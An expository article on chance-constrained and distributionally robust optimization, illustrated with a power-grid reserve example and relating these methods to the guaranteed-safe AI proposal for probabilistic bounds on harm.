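# Chance-constrained and distributionally robust optimization, and what guaranteed-safe AI adds to them

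## Chance constraints and the terms of a probabilistic guarantee

Chance-constrained optimization, a branch of operations research, finds the best decision that satisfies a requirement with at least a stated probability. It is used when people must decide before they know everything that affects the outcome. Distributionally robust optimization extends the method to planners who don't know the probability distribution they face, by finding a decision that meets the requirement under every distribution in some set. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, list applications of chance constraints in finance, healthcare, power systems, transport, supply chains and wireless communications. Since 2024 a group of AI researchers has proposed, under the name guaranteed-safe AI, that AI systems should carry a similar guarantee that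 puts an upper bound on the probability that they cause harm.

### A reserve of x megawatts

A grid operator has to decide how many megawatts (MW) of spare generating capacity, x, to hold in reserve. Demand and supply never match the forecast exactly, and the imbalance between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 MW. A positive imbalance means the grid lacks power. The operator pays for each MW of reserve and accepts a shortfall at most 5% of the time.

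Here x is the decision and the imbalance, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), is the uncertain quantity. The constraint takes the general form g(x, ξ) ≤ 0. In this case g(x, ξ) = ξ − x, so the constraint holds whenever the imbalance is no larger than the reserve. The violation probability V(x) is the true probability that a given decision breaks the constraint, and the risk level ε is the largest violation probability that the operator accepts, here 0.05. A chance constraint then requires

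P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

which is another way of writing V(x) ≤ ε. The violation probability is a fact about the decision and the world, while the risk level is somebody's choice. The literature does not always keep them apart: Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, use "violation probability" for both. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 0.05 or less as the typical choice of ε for a cautious decision-maker.

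Suppose the operator's imbalance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 MW. A standard normal variable stays below 1.645 with probability 0.95, so the smallest reserve that meets the constraint is 1.645 × 100 = 164.5 MW. (The more familiar 1.96 cuts off 2.5% at each end, but only a shortfall violates this constraint, so the full 5% belongs at the upper end.) A 200 MW reserve would lower the violation probability to 2.3%, but it is 35.5 MW more than the constraint requires. Under a normal distribution, stricter risk levels raise the reserve fairly slowly: 1% requires 232.6 MW and 0.1% requires 309 MW. A bank would call the 164.5 MW a Value-at-Risk, the level that losses exceed with probability at most ε.

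### Almost all of the time, or always

The operator could have chosen a stricter, worst-case constraint, called a robust constraint, which requires g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every possible value of ξ. No finite reserve can satisfy it under a normal distribution, because the distribution has no upper limit. If engineers could show that the imbalance never exceeds 500 MW, a 500 MW reserve would be enough, but that is about three times the reserve needed under the chance constraint.

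Replacing a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one requires someone to choose a probability distribution, and the meaning of that distribution varies. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) note that it sometimes describes how likely different situations are and sometimes only how important the designer considers them. In one of their examples, the parameters of a control system are unknown, so they draw values uniformly from a square and design a controller that misses its performance limit on at most 1% of that square. This 1% is a share of the square's area, and it would predict how many real systems will miss the limit only if their parameters were spread evenly over the square.

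The subject began with this same choice between worst case and probability. In the 1950s Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were working on a model to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the team first set the problem up as a game against nature, planning for the worst move nature could make. They disliked the "clairvoyant malevolence" that this attributed to the weather. The company, as the major supplier of a product of national importance, also had a policy of meeting all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could possibly meet. The team discovered that this had already happened several times, and that only extraordinary measures outside the company's control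 had relieved the crisis. So they looked for a way to write down a policy that holds almost all of the time.

*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) presented the heating-oil model, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave the method its general form. In both papers, the planner chooses a rule that fixes in advance how she will respond to what she observes. A constant reserve of x MW is the simplest such rule. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) worked out conditions under which a planner can replace the random problem with one that contains no random elements. The inequality x ≥ 164.5 is a small example of such a replacement.

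The heating-oil example also illustrates the main objection to chance constraints. When demand exceeded supply, somebody had to act, but a chance constraint does not account for what they did or what it cost. In 1981 *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared the method with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of later corrections in the model. The paper concluded that chance-constrained programming is seriously deficient as a modelling technique, and found little evidence in the applied literature that people used it with the necessary care. The same objection applies to the reserve example. A 5% limit allows 438 hours of shortfall a year and treats a shortfall of 1 MW the same as one of 300 MW. An operator who can put a price on a shortfall probably ought to do so. Chance constraints make more sense where nobody can agree on the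 price, or where a regulator has already set the limit as a frequency.

### Several requirements at once

Most systems must meet more than one requirement. Suppose the grid consists of ten zones with lines too weak to share reserve, and each zone has an imbalance like the one above. Individual chance constraints limit the probability of a shortfall in each zone, while a joint chance constraint limits the probability that any zone runs short. If every zone holds 164.5 MW of reserve and the imbalances are independent, all ten individual constraints hold at 5%, but at least one zone runs short 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. Miller and Wagner analysed the joint form in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965).

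Planners often reduce a joint constraint to individual ones with the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of the ten zones has at most a 0.5% chance of a shortfall, the chance of a shortfall anywhere on the grid is at most 5%, whatever the dependence between zones. Each zone then needs 257.6 MW, which is very nearly the right amount if the imbalances are independent. But if a single weather front pushed all ten imbalances to the same value, 164.5 MW per zone would be enough, and the operator would have paid for 931 MW that the grid didn't need. The operator could also divide the 5% unequally between the zones, though Geng and Xie warn that a good division is usually difficult to find. They describe an exact alternative, which replaces the ten constraints with one on the largest of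 the ten shortfalls, but this may lose the structure that made the separate constraints easy to handle.

### What the decision-maker knows

So far the operator has known the distribution of the imbalance, and checking the chance constraint has been a matter of computation. Often the operator will know only some of its features, such as the mean and the standard deviation, and have no idea of its shape. The true distribution then lies somewhere in an ambiguity set, here the set of all distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires

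P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε for every distribution P in the set.

This set includes the normal distribution, so the reserve must be at least 164.5 MW. It also includes distributions that put more than 5% of their probability above 164.5 MW, so the reserve must be larger than that. This is still worst-case reasoning, but the operator prepares for the worst distribution of imbalances rather than the worst single imbalance. The guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true distribution is in the set.

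An operator may also have nothing but a record of past imbalances. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) argue in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach* that this is normal in complex applications, where the uncertain quantity stands for parts of the world nobody can model satisfactorily. They recommend choosing the decision directly from the observations, without first fitting a model. The mathematics usually assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution.

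### The next event and the data

A guarantee based on data involves a second probability. Say the operator takes 90 past imbalances, assumes they are i.i.d., and sets the reserve equal to the largest. If all 90 hours happened to be calm, the reserve will be too small, and the record will not show it. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains formally that the decision depends on the sample, so both the decision and its violation probability are random variables.

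The operator can work out how likely such bad luck is. There is some level that the true imbalance exceeds 5% of the time. The reserve has a violation probability above 5% only if all 90 observations fell below that level. Each does so with probability 0.95, and all 90 do so with probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The operator can therefore claim 99% confidence that the violation probability is at most 5%. In general, for a decision x_N computed from N observations, the claim is

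Pᴺ(V(x_N) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − β.

The outer probability Pᴺ is taken over the samples that the operator might have drawn, and the violation probability V inside it concerns the next imbalance. The confidence parameter β, here 0.01, is the probability of drawing samples for which the stated bound is false. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes it as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of observations. The calculation does not assume a normal distribution, which makes its result more conservative. If the imbalance is normal, the largest of 90 observations has a median of about 242 MW, whereas 164.5 MW would suffice for an operator who knew the distribution.

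Confusing the two probabilities in either direction produces a false claim. An operator who mistakes β for ε will claim that the reserve falls short at most 1% of the time, when the data support only a 5% limit. The reverse mistake leads to the claim that there is a 5% chance the reserve is inadequate and that otherwise there will be no shortfalls, when even an adequate reserve may fall short in one hour out of twenty.

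The mistake is easiest to make when the two numbers are equal, as they commonly are in nuclear safety. Engineers there use Wilks' formula, which gives the number of observations needed to bound a quantile with a given confidence. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field at the beginning of the 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Bounding the 95% quantile with 95% confidence takes 59 observations, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it a "remarkable weakness" of this 0.95/0.95 method that a repeat of the exercise has a non-negligible probability of giving a higher limit. When the limit is the largest of 59 observations, a second set of 59 will indeed give a higher limit half of the time. This does not refute the guarantee,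 which is only that the limit probably lies above the 95% quantile, because two different limits can both lie above it.

Reducing ε also takes far more data than reducing β. In the reserve example, cutting β from 1% to one in ten billion raises the number of observations from 90 to 449. Cutting ε from 5% to 0.5%, with β left at 1%, raises it to 919. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) makes the same point about a wider class of problems, where the required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. Campi and colleagues therefore suggest values of β such as 10⁻¹⁰ and treat them as zero in practice. That seems reasonable for the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, but β covers no other risk. If the 449 hours come from a year before the region's wind farms opened, today's imbalances follow a different distribution, and the bound may well be false however small β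 is.

### The proposal for AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier computes or bounds how far the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. For example, if an autonomous vehicle has driven a million miles without intervention, they write that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles, provided that other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. On the two-level reading, that "probably" is weak. If each mile counts as an independent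 trial, the claim has an ε of one in a million and a β of 0.37. At the more usual β of 0.05, the same test only supports an upper bound of about three failures per million miles.

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal can be written in the older notation. The AI system's policy replaces the reserve x, the course of events replaces ξ, the specification supplies the constraint, and ε is the accepted probability of harm. If the world model returns a set of distributions, that set is an ambiguity set. Operations researchers have worked with these objects for decades, and banks and grid operators have learned what happens when the assumed distribution is wrong. The question is what guaranteed-safe AI adds to these methods, and whether its world models and verifiers can justify a bound on harm where a chance constraint could not.

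## Solving a chance constraint when the distribution is known

The operator could calculate the 164.5 MW reserve in one line because there was one decision to make and one normally distributed variable to allow for. With several decisions and normal uncertainty, a similar calculation gives a curved constraint that software can still handle quickly. For other distributions, exact solutions are rare, and planners usually either accept a more cautious decision or work from random samples.

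### From a normal distribution to a cone

Suppose the operator can buy reserve from two sources. Gas plants deliver every megawatt they promise. Factories that agree to switch off machinery on request deliver a random fraction a of what they promise. This fraction is roughly normal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2, and is independent of the imbalance ξ. If the operator buys x₁ MW from the gas plants and x₂ MW from the factories, the grid runs short when ξ − x₁ − a·x₂ is positive.

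For any given purchase this quantity is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is −x₁ − 0.9x₂ and its variance is 100² + (0.2x₂)². A normal variable stays at or below zero with probability 0.95 or more exactly when its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. The chance constraint is therefore the same as

1.645 √(100² + (0.2x₂)²) ≤ x₁ + 0.9x₂,

which contains no random quantities. If the operator buys 100 MW from the factories, she needs 77.7 MW from the gas plants instead of 164.5 MW, so the factories' first 100 MW replaces 86.7 MW of gas. To replace the remaining 77.7 MW she needs another 96 MW from the factories, because their unreliability matters more as she depends on them more.

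The general form is the constraint aᵀx ≤ b, where the vector a is normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The same steps turn it into

μᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the level that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − ε. The square root is the length of a vector that depends linearly on the decision. A constraint that keeps such a length below a linear function is a second-order cone constraint, and standard solvers handle problems with thousands of them. Geng and Xie trace the result to Kataoka in 1963 and add the condition that ε is at most 1/2. Above 1/2, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is negative, and the inequality no longer describes a cone.

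### Convexity and its limits

The cone is easy to handle because it is convex, which means that if two decisions satisfy the constraint, so does every weighted average of them. When the objective is also convex, a solver that finds no better decision nearby has found the best one overall.

Prékopa found a much wider family of convex cases. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, which implies a single peak and tails that shrink at least exponentially. Examples include the normal, the exponential and the uniform distribution on a convex set. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) state his result in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. If ξ is log-concave and A is a fixed matrix, the decisions x for which P(Ax ≥ ξ) ≥ 1 − ε form a convex set. This is because the probability p(x) = P(Ax ≥ ξ) is log-concave in x when the density of ξ is log-concave.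 The midpoint of two decisions x and y therefore has a probability of at least √(p(x)p(y)), so if both decisions reach 95%, the midpoint does too.

This covers joint constraints, so if the imbalances in the ten zones are jointly normal, the safe combinations of reserves form a convex set whatever their correlations. It doesn't cover random coefficients that multiply the decision, such as the factories' delivery fraction. For a single constraint of that kind, Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Lagoa, Li and Sznaier that requires a symmetric log-concave density and ε below 1/2.

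Without log-concavity, the set of safe decisions can be nonconvex even in very small problems. Suppose two zones cannot share reserve. Zone A needs 300 MW of reserve in 4% of hours, zone B needs 300 MW in a different 4%, and neither needs any in the remaining hours. The operator accepts a shortfall somewhere in at most 5% of hours. She can put 300 MW in either zone and nothing in the other, and the grid will run short in 4% of hours. But the midpoint of these two plans, with 150 MW in each zone, fails in both kinds of hour, or 8% of the time. The safe decisions form an L-shaped region with two corners, and a solver that starts near one corner may never find a cheaper plan at the other. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give an example with nine possible outcomes and three such corners. Geng and Xie warn that the number of corners in larger problems can be astronomical or even infinite.

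A solver also needs to evaluate the violation probability, which can be hard even when the safe set is convex. Suppose the coefficients of aᵀx ≤ b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The safe set is convex for ε below 1/2, but the violation probability is the volume that a plane cuts off a cube with as many dimensions as there are coefficients. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite Khachiyan's proof that no algorithm can compute this volume efficiently to high precision unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Simulation gives a rougher estimate, but estimating a 5% violation probability to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 180,000 random draws, and the solver may need an estimate for every decision it tries.

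Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a convex set and a computable probability a "rare commodity". Geng and Xie report that the general problem is strongly NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a constant factor of the optimum. Both results concern the worst instances, and many practical problems are easier, but the results explain why most of the literature is about substitutes.

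### Conditional Value-at-Risk as a substitute

The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when g(x, ξ) is positive and 0 otherwise. The step causes the non-convexity. One remedy is to replace it with a convex function that never falls below it. For any t > 0, the ramp [1 + g/t]₊ is such a function, where [·]₊ sets negative values to zero. The ramp is zero until g reaches −t, then rises in a straight line and passes through 1 at g = 0. Its average is therefore at least the violation probability, so a decision that keeps the average at or below ε satisfies the chance constraint.

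Multiplying that condition by t/ε and writing τ for −t gives

τ + (1/ε) E[g(x, ξ) − τ]₊ ≤ 0.

The planner can choose the ramp, so she picks the τ that minimizes the left-hand side. The minimum is the Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) of g, which for a continuous distribution is the average of g in the worst ε share of cases. The τ that achieves it is the Value-at-Risk. CVaR is never smaller than Value-at-Risk, so the substitute is conservative, and it is convex in x whenever g is. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit the idea to Rockafellar and Uryasev. They also show that no other substitute of this type is tighter, since every convex, non-decreasing, non-negative function that equals 1 at zero lies on or above some ramp. Bank regulators use the same measure in capital rules, under the name expected shortfall.

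In the single-zone example, the CVaR constraint requires the reserve to cover the average imbalance in the worst 5% of hours. For a normal distribution this is 100 × φ(1.645)/0.05, where φ is the standard normal density, or about 206 MW, which is 42 MW more than the chance constraint requires. With the larger reserve, shortfalls occur in 2.0% of hours instead of 5%, or about 171 hours a year instead of 438. The energy that customers go without falls by about two thirds, from 18,300 to 6,300 megawatt-hours a year.

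CVaR also depends on the size of shortfalls, whereas the chance constraint depends only on their frequency. Suppose the imbalance is always 1,000 MW in the worst 1% of hours, and the other hours are unchanged. The chance constraint still requires 164.5 MW, because shortfalls are no more frequent than before, but the CVaR constraint now requires 353 MW. An operator who cares how bad shortfalls are therefore has good reason to choose CVaR in its own right. If she only wants to meet a 5% frequency limit, using CVaR under the original distribution means paying for 42 MW she doesn't need.

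CVaR can also be hard to compute, especially when g adds up many independent variables. For such cases, Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the ramp with an exponential function. Because the variables are independent, the average of the exponential of their sum is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is usually simple. This Bernstein approximation is even more conservative than CVaR, and it requires 245 MW in the reserve example.

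They tested it by dividing one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets to maximise a profit target that the portfolio would miss at most 5% of the time. The solution gave a target of 5.9 cents, which the portfolio missed in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations. Since this used very little of the allowed risk, they raised the risk level inside the approximation to 30% and checked the result by simulation. The target rose to 6.9 cents, and the portfolio missed it 4.3% of the time. Their statistical upper limit on the target for any portfolio was 8.0 cents. This kind of tuning seems well worth the effort at a 5% risk level, but it depends on measuring the violation probability reliably by simulation, which takes a lot of computation when ε is tiny.

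### The cost of splitting a joint constraint

CVaR and the Bernstein approximation are simplest to apply to one constraint at a time, so planners often use the union bound to split a joint constraint into m separate ones. They usually give each an equal share ε/m of the risk level. A planner would prefer to choose the shares together with the decision, but Nemirovski and Shapiro note that this makes their approximation nonconvex.

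The choice of split can matter a great deal. In the two-zone example, an equal split allows each zone a shortfall in 2.5% of hours. Each zone's bad hours make up 4%, so each zone needs 300 MW, for a total of 600 MW. A split of 4% for one zone and 1% for the other needs 300 MW in total, which is the true optimum.

Correlation between zones also makes the union bound require more reserve than necessary, because the bound counts an hour in which five zones fail together as five failures. The table compares the 257.6 MW per zone that the equal split requires in the ten-zone grid with the smallest equal reserve per zone that meets the joint 5% limit. It assumes that the imbalances are jointly normal and that every pair of zones has the same correlation.

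| Correlation between zones | Reserve needed per zone | Excess from the split, all ten zones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256.8 MW | 8 MW |
| 0.5 | 245 MW | about 130 MW |
| 0.9 | 208 MW | about 500 MW |
| 1 | 164.5 MW | 931 MW |

With moderate correlation, the split wastes little reserve here, about 5% of the total. The waste becomes serious as the correlation nears 1 and grows with the number of constraints. With 1,000 perfectly correlated zones, the split would require 389 MW in each, though 164.5 MW in each would still be enough.

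### Sample average approximation

Another approach, sample average approximation, keeps the joint constraint whole but replaces the known distribution with N samples ξ₁, …, ξ_N drawn from it. The planner then looks for the decision with the best objective value among those that violate the constraint in at most a share α of the samples. Setting α = 0 gives the scenario approach, in which the decision must satisfy the constraint in every sample.

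With a single reserve, 1,000 samples and α = 5%, the operator may ignore the 50 largest imbalances and cover the next largest. With ten zones, it is not obvious which 50 samples to ignore, because one sample may have a large imbalance in the north and another in the south. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose them. Luedtke and Ahmed (2008), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that finding the best choice is NP-hard even in a very special case.

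Planners therefore give the choice to an integer-programming solver. Each sample gets a variable zᵢ that is either 0 or 1, and the problem becomes

g(x, ξᵢ) ≤ M·zᵢ for every sample i, with z₁ + … + z_N ≤ αN,

where M is a number large enough to make the constraint harmless. When zᵢ is 0 the decision must satisfy sample i, and when zᵢ is 1 the solver ignores it. In a joint constraint all ten zones share the same zᵢ, so an hour with five failures counts once and the operator avoids the cost of the split.

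A large M makes this formulation hard to solve. Solvers begin by letting each zᵢ take fractional values, and when M is large, a tiny fraction is enough to switch a constraint off, so the early estimates of the cost are far too low. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe 36 test problems, each with 2,000 or 2,500 samples, in which a planner hires servers and then assigns them to clients. The plain formulation solved none of them within an hour. An algorithm that replaced the M terms with tighter inequalities solved all but two, and came within 0.1% of the optimum on those two.

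Luedtke and Ahmed's statistical guarantee depends on setting α slightly above or below the true risk level ε. Setting it above gives a lower bound on the cost. The best decision for the real problem violates each sample with probability at most ε, so by Hoeffding's inequality it violates more than a share α of the samples with probability at most exp(−2N(α − ε)²). Otherwise that decision is also available in the sample problem, whose optimum can then cost no more. For confidence 1 − β the planner needs

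N ≥ ln(1/β) / (2(α − ε)²),

or about 23,000 samples for ε = 5%, α = 6% and β = 1%.

Setting α below ε gives decisions that meet the real constraint with high confidence. This takes more samples, because we have to rule out every unsafe decision that might look safe in the sample. If there are K possible decisions, the union bound replaces ln(1/β) with ln(K/β). An operator choosing a whole number of megawatts between 0 and 500 would need about 54,000 samples with α = 4%. Making the same choice for each of ten zones would take about 334,000 samples and as many integer variables.

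Küçükyavuz and Jiang consider such sample sizes much too large in practice, but also report that solutions from small samples often violate the original constraint. A reasonable compromise is to solve the problem with as many samples as the solver can handle, then test the resulting decision on a fresh set. The test concerns only one decision, so it needs no allowance for other possible decisions. If a plan fails in 440 of 10,000 fresh samples, the operator can be more than 99% confident that its violation probability is below 5%.

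Luedtke and Ahmed recommend sampling for risk levels of around 1% or 5%, where the decision-maker accepts some risk to reduce cost. For levels such as one in a million, they consider the cautious convex approximations more useful. Confirming with 99% confidence that even a single decision meets that level would take 4.6 million samples without a failure. At any risk level, the samples come from the distribution that the operator has assumed, so if real imbalances have heavier tails than the normal distribution, the operator cannot discover this by drawing more samples.

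## Ambiguity sets built from moments, shape and divergence

An operator who doubts that imbalances are normal can use a distributionally robust chance constraint, which limits the worst-case violation probability over all distributions P in the ambiguity set 𝒫:

sup P(g(x, ξ) > 0) ≤ ε, with the supremum over all P in 𝒫.

Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, call a chance constraint pessimistic if it must hold under every distribution in the ambiguity set, and optimistic if it must hold under at least one. The optimistic version is useful in statistics for finding a distribution that could have produced the data. It is useless for setting reserves, because an operator who knew only the mean and standard deviation could satisfy it with no reserve.

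### Known mean and standard deviation

The idea of planning for the worst distribution with given moments goes back to Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958). A seller has to order stock knowing only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Scarf looked for the order with the best expected profit under the least favourable demand distribution. The mean and standard deviation also bound the probability that demand exceeds the stock.

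Take a reserve of r MW and any number u ≥ 0. If the imbalance reaches r, then (ξ + u)² is at least (r + u)². The average of (ξ + u)² is σ² + u², and a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. So

P(ξ ≥ r) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (r + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest when u = σ²/r, where it equals σ²/(σ² + r²). This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's. Setting it equal to ε gives the reserve

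x = σ√((1 − ε)/ε),

which for ε = 5% is 100 × √19, or about 436 MW.

No reserve smaller than 436 MW would be enough. Suppose the operator holds just under 400 MW. An imbalance that equals 400 MW in one hour out of 17 and −25 MW in the other 16 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 MW, and it causes a shortfall in 5.9% of hours. The distribution that determines the 436 MW reserve has the same form, with 5% of its probability at 436 MW and 95% at about −23 MW. An operator who held only the 164.5 MW that suffices for a normal distribution could face shortfalls in up to 27% of hours.

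El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-case Value-at-Risk and robust portfolio optimization*, applied this reasoning to investors who know only bounds on the mean and covariance of their returns. Küçükyavuz and Jiang credit them with the general result for a single constraint aᵀx ≤ b, which Calafiore and El Ghaoui, and separately Wagner, also found. If the vector a has mean μ and covariance Σ, the robust constraint is

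μᵀx + √((1 − ε)/ε) √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

This is the cone constraint for normal uncertainty with a larger multiplier, 4.36 instead of 1.645 at a 5% risk level. The operator can therefore drop the assumption of normality without making the problem harder to solve. The multiplier is never negative, so the constraint is convex at every risk level, unlike the normal version.

The larger multiplier also changes which resources are worth buying. The factories in the earlier example deliver a random fraction of the reserve they promise, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.2. If the distributions are normal, an operator can meet the 5% limit with 196 MW from factories alone. If she knows only the means, the standard deviations and that delivery is uncorrelated with the imbalance, she needs 1,949 MW. At risk levels below 4.7%, no amount of factory reserve is enough, because factories with this mean and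 standard deviation might deliver nothing in up to 4.7% of hours.

All of this assumes that the operator knows the moments exactly, but in practice she has to estimate them. Delage and Ye proposed a set that allows for estimation error. The true mean may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the estimate, and the covariance has only an upper limit. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that a single chance constraint over this set still reduces to a second-order cone constraint. If the mean imbalance could be up to 10 MW and the standard deviation up to 110 MW, the reserve rises from 436 to 489 MW.

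### What a single peak is worth

Pukelsheim, in *The Three Sigma Rule* (1994), calls Chebyshev's inequality a "rough, general bound" and notes many attempts to tighten it with further assumptions. One is that the distribution is unimodal, meaning its density rises to a single peak and then falls. This rules out the two-point distributions above, which have two peaks. Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin (1982), in *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions*, showed that a unimodal variable lies k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 4/(9k²), for k ≥ 2. This is less than half of Chebyshev's limit of 1/k².

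A reserve needs a limit on one side only. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive it with the same device as in Cantelli's inequality. They shift the variable by u, apply the two-sided result, and find that u = σ²/r is again the best choice. This gives

P(ξ ≥ r) ≤ (4/9) σ²/(σ² + r²), provided that r² ≥ (5/3)σ².

Solving for the reserve gives x = σ√(4/(9ε) − 1) for any ε up to 1/6. At 5% this is 281 MW, 155 MW less than before.

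A unimodal distribution can reach this limit too. Suppose the imbalance is −36 MW in 85% of hours, and in the other 15% is equally likely to take any value between −36 and 439 MW. This distribution has the right mean and standard deviation, and the imbalance exceeds 281 MW in 5% of hours. This worst case is much less artificial than an imbalance that takes only two values.

The table gives the reserve for several descriptions of the imbalance, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 MW. If the distribution is symmetric, a surplus is as likely as a shortage of the same size, so half of each two-sided limit applies to shortages.

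| What the operator assumes | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 436 MW | 995 MW | 3,161 MW |
| Symmetric | 316 MW | 707 MW | 2,236 MW |
| Single peak | 281 MW | 659 MW | 2,106 MW |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 211 MW | 471 MW | 1,491 MW |
| Normal | 164.5 MW | 232.6 MW | 309 MW |

The lower reserve depends on the modeller's claim that the imbalances have no second cluster, even far out in the tail. A 400 MW power station that fails without warning in 2% of hours could easily produce such a cluster. If the claim is false and only the mean and standard deviation are right, a 281 MW reserve may fall short in up to 11.25% of hours.

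Data can refute this claim more easily than support it. Mercadier and Strobel tested stock returns for 1,748 firms in 44 countries, after filtering out changes in volatility. They failed to reject a single peak in 96% of cases and normality in 54%, which makes a single peak a far more defensible assumption than normality. But each test covered one quarter, which has only about 63 trading days, so a second peak containing 1% of the probability would contribute less than one observation on average. An operator would do better to argue from what causes the imbalances, for example by showing that no single failure can remove hundreds of megawatts at once.

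Assumptions about shape also matter in larger problems, where even a weak one can save money. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a study by Li and colleagues that scheduled generation on a standard 30-bus test network with uncertain output from two wind farms. Adding unimodality to the known moments lowered the cost in every case compared. Li and colleagues then gradually weakened the assumption by raising a parameter α, which allows less peaked distributions as it grows. The cost rose very slowly toward that of the moments-only set and matched it only once α exceeded 10,000.

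### When the worst-case CVaR gives the same answer

For a known normal distribution, replacing the chance constraint with a CVaR constraint raised the reserve from 164.5 to 206 MW. When only the mean and covariance are known, the same replacement does not increase the reserve, because the worst-case chance constraint and the worst-case CVaR constraint are equivalent for a single constraint. Küçükyavuz and Jiang attribute this result to Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem.

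The reserve example shows why. Let A be the worst 5% of hours, and let 1_A equal 1 in those hours and 0 otherwise. Since the imbalance averages zero, the average of ξ·1_A equals the average of ξ·(1_A − ε). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most σ√(ε(1 − ε)), the product of the standard deviations of ξ and 1_A. Dividing by ε gives the average imbalance in the worst hours, which is at most σ√((1 − ε)/ε), or 436 MW again. In the two-point worst case, the worst 5% of hours all have the same imbalance, so their average equals the smallest imbalance among them. A reserve of 436 MW therefore also covers the average imbalance in the worst 5% of hours.

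Joint constraints are harder. Hanasusanto and colleagues explain that the CVaR approximation becomes exact if the planner scales the separate constraints correctly, but finding the best scaling and the best decision together seems hard. The planner can instead use the union bound, and splitting the 5% equally among ten zones gives 1,411 MW per zone. If the operator knows only each zone's mean and standard deviation, and not how the imbalances move together, this split adds no unnecessary margin, because the ten shortfalls could all occur in different hours.

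Hanasusanto and colleagues found a class of joint constraints that solvers can handle exactly. The random quantities must not multiply the decision, their possible values must form a cone (all real numbers, for instance), and the ambiguity set must describe spread by a measure that scales in proportion to the variable. The mean absolute deviation does this, but the variance quadruples when the variable doubles. They solved problems with more than 320,000 safety conditions, and proved that relaxing any of the three requirements even slightly makes the general problem strongly NP-hard.

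Measuring spread by the mean absolute deviation has a drawback, though. A normal imbalance with a standard deviation of 100 MW has a mean absolute deviation of about 80 MW. An operator who knew only this number and the mean would need 798 MW in a single zone, because the zone can have a huge imbalance in a few hours without raising its mean absolute deviation much.

### Solving the same problem at a smaller risk level

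Another way to build an ambiguity set is to choose a nominal distribution, such as the normal, and include every distribution within some distance of it. For certain distance measures, the planner can solve the ordinary chance-constrained problem under the nominal distribution, with a smaller risk level in place of ε. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, call this smaller number the perturbed risk level. It is the largest α such that any event with nominal probability at most α has probability at most ε under every distribution in the set.

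The simplest case is a cap M on the likelihood ratio, so that no outcome is more than M times as likely as under the nominal distribution. An event with nominal probability ε/M then has a true probability of at most ε, so α = ε/M. With M = 2 and a normal nominal distribution, the operator solves for 2.5% instead of 5% and holds 196 MW. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, use the same kind of set for a planner who knows the nominal distribution and works from samples of it, although the true distribution may be different.

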